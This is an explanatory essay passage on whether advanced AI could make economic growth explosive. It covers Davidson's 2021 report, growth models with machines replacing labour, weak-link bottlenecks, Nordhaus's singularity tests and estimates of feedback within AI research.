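The table shows the forecast that each account of history implies on its own. The entries for the chance of acceleration are mostly qualitative because only Roodman's curve comes with a usable probability.

| Account of history | Expected growth this century | Chance of a further acceleration | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken hyperbola | 30% a year by about 2043, then far beyond | Almost certain | Output fails to double between 2019 and about 2028 |
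| Hyperbola interrupted by the demographic transition | 2.5% a year or less, falling as population levels off | Low while output adds no inventors, high if it starts to do so again | The link from output to inventors returns, but growth stays slow |
| Separate stages | About 3–4% a year until the next stage, then anything from 19% a year to a doubling every two weeks | Substantial, but with no reliable date | Growth fades steadily within the present stage, or no new stage appears long after 2162 |
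| One transition since farming began | 2.5% a year or less | Low on historical grounds, since there is no earlier case to learn from | Reliable data show growth rising gradually before 1500, or a second lasting jump occurs |
| Additive productivity with occasional jumps | Productivity growth in the leading economies falls from about 0.9% a year to 0.5% by 2100 | Another jump is possible, but growth would then fade again | Productivity grows by a constant percentage for several decades |

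Only the first row gives a distinctive prediction for the next few years, and that prediction is close to failing. At 3% annual growth, output in 2028 will be about 30% above its 2019 level, rather than the predicted 100%. Roodman's model includes random variation, so missing the date would not strictly refute it, but would add to the long series of errors in the same direction since 1960.

The other four accounts all allow growth of roughly 2–4% a year for the next two decades, so growth in that range would do little to distinguish them. A decline to 1% over a longer period, as population levelled off and poorer countries caught up, would be more informative. It would fit an interrupted hyperbola or additive productivity, but fit poorly with a stage with a constant growth rate. The interrupted hyperbola and the single transition differ most if output again starts to increase the number of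 inventors. The old acceleration should then return under the interrupted hyperbola, while the single transition gives no historical reason to expect it.

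## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

If people could spend output on machines that do inventors' work, more output would again lead to more inventors. Davidson examined this possibility in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a roughly 80% chance of "transformative" AI by 2100, meaning AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year. Davidson found no strong reasons in economics to dismiss such a forecast. He concluded that growth above 30% a year is plausible this century but far from certain.

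### Machines as workers

Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person can. Total labour would then be people plus robots, and anyone with money to invest could add robots. More output would again lead to more labour, as it did before birth rates fell, so he expects growth to accelerate again by default.

Davidson reaches the same conclusion from models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century. In these models, extra capital becomes less and less useful because there are too few people to work with it. A firm that keeps buying laptops, for example, eventually has more laptops than people to use them. If software could also do the users' work, this limit would disappear. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the literature on such models, and Davidson drew on an earlier draft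 of it.

The models differ on how capable the AI has to be. In many, growth explodes if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other, rises above 1. Above that level, enough capital can replace any worker. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automating a fixed set of tasks gives growth only a temporary boost, so firms have to keep automating new tasks to sustain it.

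Davidson's remaining argument is the ignorance story, in which past changes in growth are a reason not to rule out another.

### A small economy run by machines

Suppose an economy has $300 trillion of capital and produces $100 trillion a year. It invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear. Each year it adds $25 trillion of capital and loses $15 trillion, so capital grows by 3.3%.

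If the number of workers is fixed and capital has an exponent of one third in the equation for output, output grows by only about 1.1%. That growth fades because depreciation rises in proportion to the capital stock, while output rises less than proportionally. Investing more speeds up growth only temporarily.

Now suppose that machines can do every job. Doubling the machines doubles output, so output grows as fast as capital:

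growth rate = investment rate × (output ÷ capital) − rate of wear

A higher investment rate now raises growth permanently. The table shows the results for three investment rates and three levels of yearly output per dollar of capital.

| Investment rate | $0.33 per dollar of capital | $0.67 | $1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% a year | 11.7% | 28.3% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 21.7% | 48.3% |
| 60% | 15% | 35% | 75% |

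The first column roughly matches today's output per dollar of capital. At that level, growth would be only 28% a year even if the economy invested all its output. Explosive growth therefore also requires machines to become cheaper or more productive. If their productivity rises by 2% a year and the economy invests 25% of its output, growth starts at about 5% and takes about 70 years to reach 30%. If productivity rises by 10% a year instead, growth reaches 30% in about eleven years.

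In these two cases the growth rate rises roughly exponentially, so output never reaches infinity on a particular date. A true hyperbola requires technology to improve faster as the economy grows, which could happen if machines also did the research. Kremer's condition for a positive scale effect, that ψ must exceed (1−φ)·λ, then applies again with machines in place of people. Here λ is the share of output due to anything that people can't multiply, including land and any task that only humans can do.

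With ψ at 1 and Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for 1−φ, growth accelerates if this fixed share is below about 32%. If natural resources account for 10% of output and machines do everything else, the share is well below that threshold. If human-only tasks account for another 25%, the share rises to 35% and growth does not accelerate, even if AI does all the research.

### What the argument takes from history

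| Premise | Does it depend on the historical growth curve? |
|---|---|
| More people once led to faster technological progress | Yes |
| Falling birth rates ended the acceleration | Yes |
| Machines will be able to do nearly all human work | No |
| People can build these machines quickly and cheaply | No |
| Research doesn't get harder too fast for AI researchers to keep up | Partly, because modern research data also bear on it |
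| No slow task or scarce resource holds back the rest of the economy | No |

The worked example uses none of the historical premises. Even if growth jumped only once, because of coal, trade and new institutions, an economy whose machines could do every job would still grow faster when it invested more. The argument can also fail even if history was hyperbolic, for instance because some essential work still needs people. A farming economy could multiply its farmers, smiths and inventors together, but an AI economy might multiply only its programmers.

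A hyperbolic history would still help the case, because it would show that this feedback once outweighed scarce land and harder research in a real economy. Davidson thinks the feedback probably played an important role, but he notes that most papers on very long-run growth emphasize a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft of the report, doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before then. If he is right, the historical analogy is much weaker, but the argument from capital replacing labour is unaffected.

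Davidson also considers whether the acceleration ended because research got harder, rather than because births fell. He reports that in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if rising output had still increased the population, even with research getting harder as fast as it did. He accepts, however, that the cause remains uncertain.

### How Davidson reaches 10%

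Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He judges that there is a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and, if it does, a more than one-third chance that it causes explosive growth, and he multiplies the two.

For the first judgment, Davidson had several estimates for 2080. AI researchers in a survey put the chance of full automation by then at about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was framed. For human-level AI, Cotra estimated about 70% in a draft report, while Davidson estimated about 15% by comparing AI with earlier technologies.

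The second judgment has much less support. Davidson thinks it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but says he spent "very little time" on that question. The question now matters more than the timing of AI. Someone who is 80% sure that the necessary AI will arrive, and who accepts his one-third chance that explosive growth would follow, gets a 27% chance of explosive growth. Changing the one third could move that figure anywhere between almost zero and 80%.

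Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow, and he considers stagnation highly plausible.

### Tasks that stay slow

The most developed objection is that a few slow tasks could limit the whole economy. Suppose production needs many tasks, and that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing too little of another. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half, total output Y depends on the output of each task as follows:

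1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

If AI makes the output of some tasks unlimited, their terms in the formula become zero. Total output then only doubles if those tasks made up half of all costs, but it rises tenfold if they made up 90% and a hundredfold if they made up 99%. Workers who move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones would add to these gains.

Economists call the tasks that remain to be automated "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can't accelerate much until firms have automated the vast majority of them. Jones points out that desktop computers have about 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive.

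Slow tasks don't necessarily prevent a period of explosive growth. A tenfold rise in output is enough for almost nine years of growth at 30%. Spread over 90 years, the same rise adds only about 2.6% a year, so whether growth becomes explosive depends largely on how quickly automation spreads.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate from American data that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If private businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

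Jones and Tonetti then use the same model to simulate two futures that differ in how fast automation proceeds. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth rises slowly and reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes reach infinity around 2060, after machines take over the last weak links. The draft is preliminary, and its record of which tasks firms automated comes from queries to ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a heroic measurement.

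A simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, gives a much earlier date. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research automated in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years, because faster research in one sector helps the others and higher output funds more research. In the simulation, bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. However, the simulation is based on trends in AI progress, while Jones and Tonetti rely on decades of automation across many industries. Their evidence covers more of the economy, but it comes from machines that could do far less than AI.

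Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have worked on both sides of this question. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, reviewed the arguments for explosive growth with Ege Erdil. *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, from Hear This Idea, discusses whether AI has to automate research to cause rapid growth. The worked example suggests that it doesn't have to, provided machines improve for some other reason. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) presents a model that links computing power, automation and economic growth, and includes the cost of adjusting to rapid investment. Users can change its assumptions and see the results, so it is better suited to comparing scenarios than to finding the most likely one.

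### Harder research, energy and regulation

Davidson answers the objection that ideas are getting harder to find by arguing that AI would let research effort grow with output, which human research effort can't keep doing once population levels off. This reply works if additional AI researchers remain useful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Some research steps have to wait for others, so a billion AI researchers might be little faster than a million. The post still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, but later.

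Physical experiments, mining and construction also take time, and governments may restrict AI or the buildings it needs. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

Davidson answers that removing such obstacles would bring enormous rewards, and that only one country would need to do it. He adds that China grew by about 9.5% a year for four decades, some businesses grow by 30% a year, and bacteria can double in minutes. These comparisons show that rapid growth is physically possible in some systems, but not that a whole economy at the technological frontier could sustain it. China was copying methods that richer countries had already developed, a growing business can hire workers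 and buy machines from the rest of the economy, and bacteria soon run out of food.

Energy is a similar case. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. He concludes that better use of materials and miniaturization can overcome physical limits. But people also want food, housing and transport, whose energy needs have not fallen nearly as much. If output grew 30% a year, it would rise about 700-fold in 25 years.

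Anton Korinek, another of Davidson's reviewers, suggested that a virtual AI economy could grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with grows more slowly. Whether that counts as explosive growth would depend on how much of the virtual output people would pay for.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for early signs of a growth explosion in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. In his model, firms can easily replace labour with rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. Information capital gradually takes over production, and growth rises without limit. In one simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth is unremarkable for decades and then rises sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rise sharply, even though almost all income goes to the owners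 of capital.

He derived six tests from this model and defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
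| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, especially in intellectual property | Positive |
| Rapid productivity growth outside information technology, as a sign of progress that official figures miss | No broad increase | Negative |

Even the positive results implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. At its recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

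Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods that improve fastest, which could speed up growth without a singularity. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they tended to move away from those goods, which slowed growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year.

Jones and Tonetti report a newer estimate by the economist Alwyn Young, in which the elasticity between capital and labour is about 0.4–0.5. That would turn the ambiguous result negative. But the estimate reflects how firms used the machines they had, and the elasticity could rise if machines became able to do new kinds of work.

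The other tests share this weakness when used as warnings. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, so his dates assume that capital will keep replacing labour at the pace of recent decades. Davidson accepts that the lack of signs is a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years of his 2021 report, but he thinks it is weak evidence about later decades.

### Feedback within AI research

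AI could also speed up its own development long before it can do every job. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts with a fixed number of computer chips. If researchers double the efficiency of the AI programs that run on them, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. In the notation used for Kremer's model, progress then accelerates only if ψ exceeds 1−φ. This condition is harder to meet than the one for an economy that can also build more chips.

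*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that progress can reach infinity at a finite date (a singularity) only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least a month, progress can still be faster than exponential, but there is no singularity.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this feedback. They ask whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calibration, it requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

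- The growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The proportional increase in research effort from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. Nobody has measured this directly.
- The number of index points that come from a 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5.

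One more index point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which staff at the AI company Anthropic said AI had made them about four times as productive. Studies done when the index was 16 points lower had found no clear gain, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

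The conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs. The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate. A wider survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2–4% per point. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. In a note about the paper published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

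Faster AI research might also do little for the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which raise output in general. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at others. AI research could then accelerate while the tasks at which AI improves slowly kept total output growing at an ordinary rate.

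### Effects on productivity so far

Investment in AI already adds to measured output, but a new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

AI's effect on productivity remains small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year. Executives may not notice small gains, and a survey of firms can miss benefits to consumers, but a change large enough to move world growth towards 30% would be hard to overlook.

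Jones and Tonetti compare two forecasts from 2024 that also imply modest effects over the following decade. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points. Even if every country gained 0.7 points, world growth would rise from a little over 3% to about 4%.
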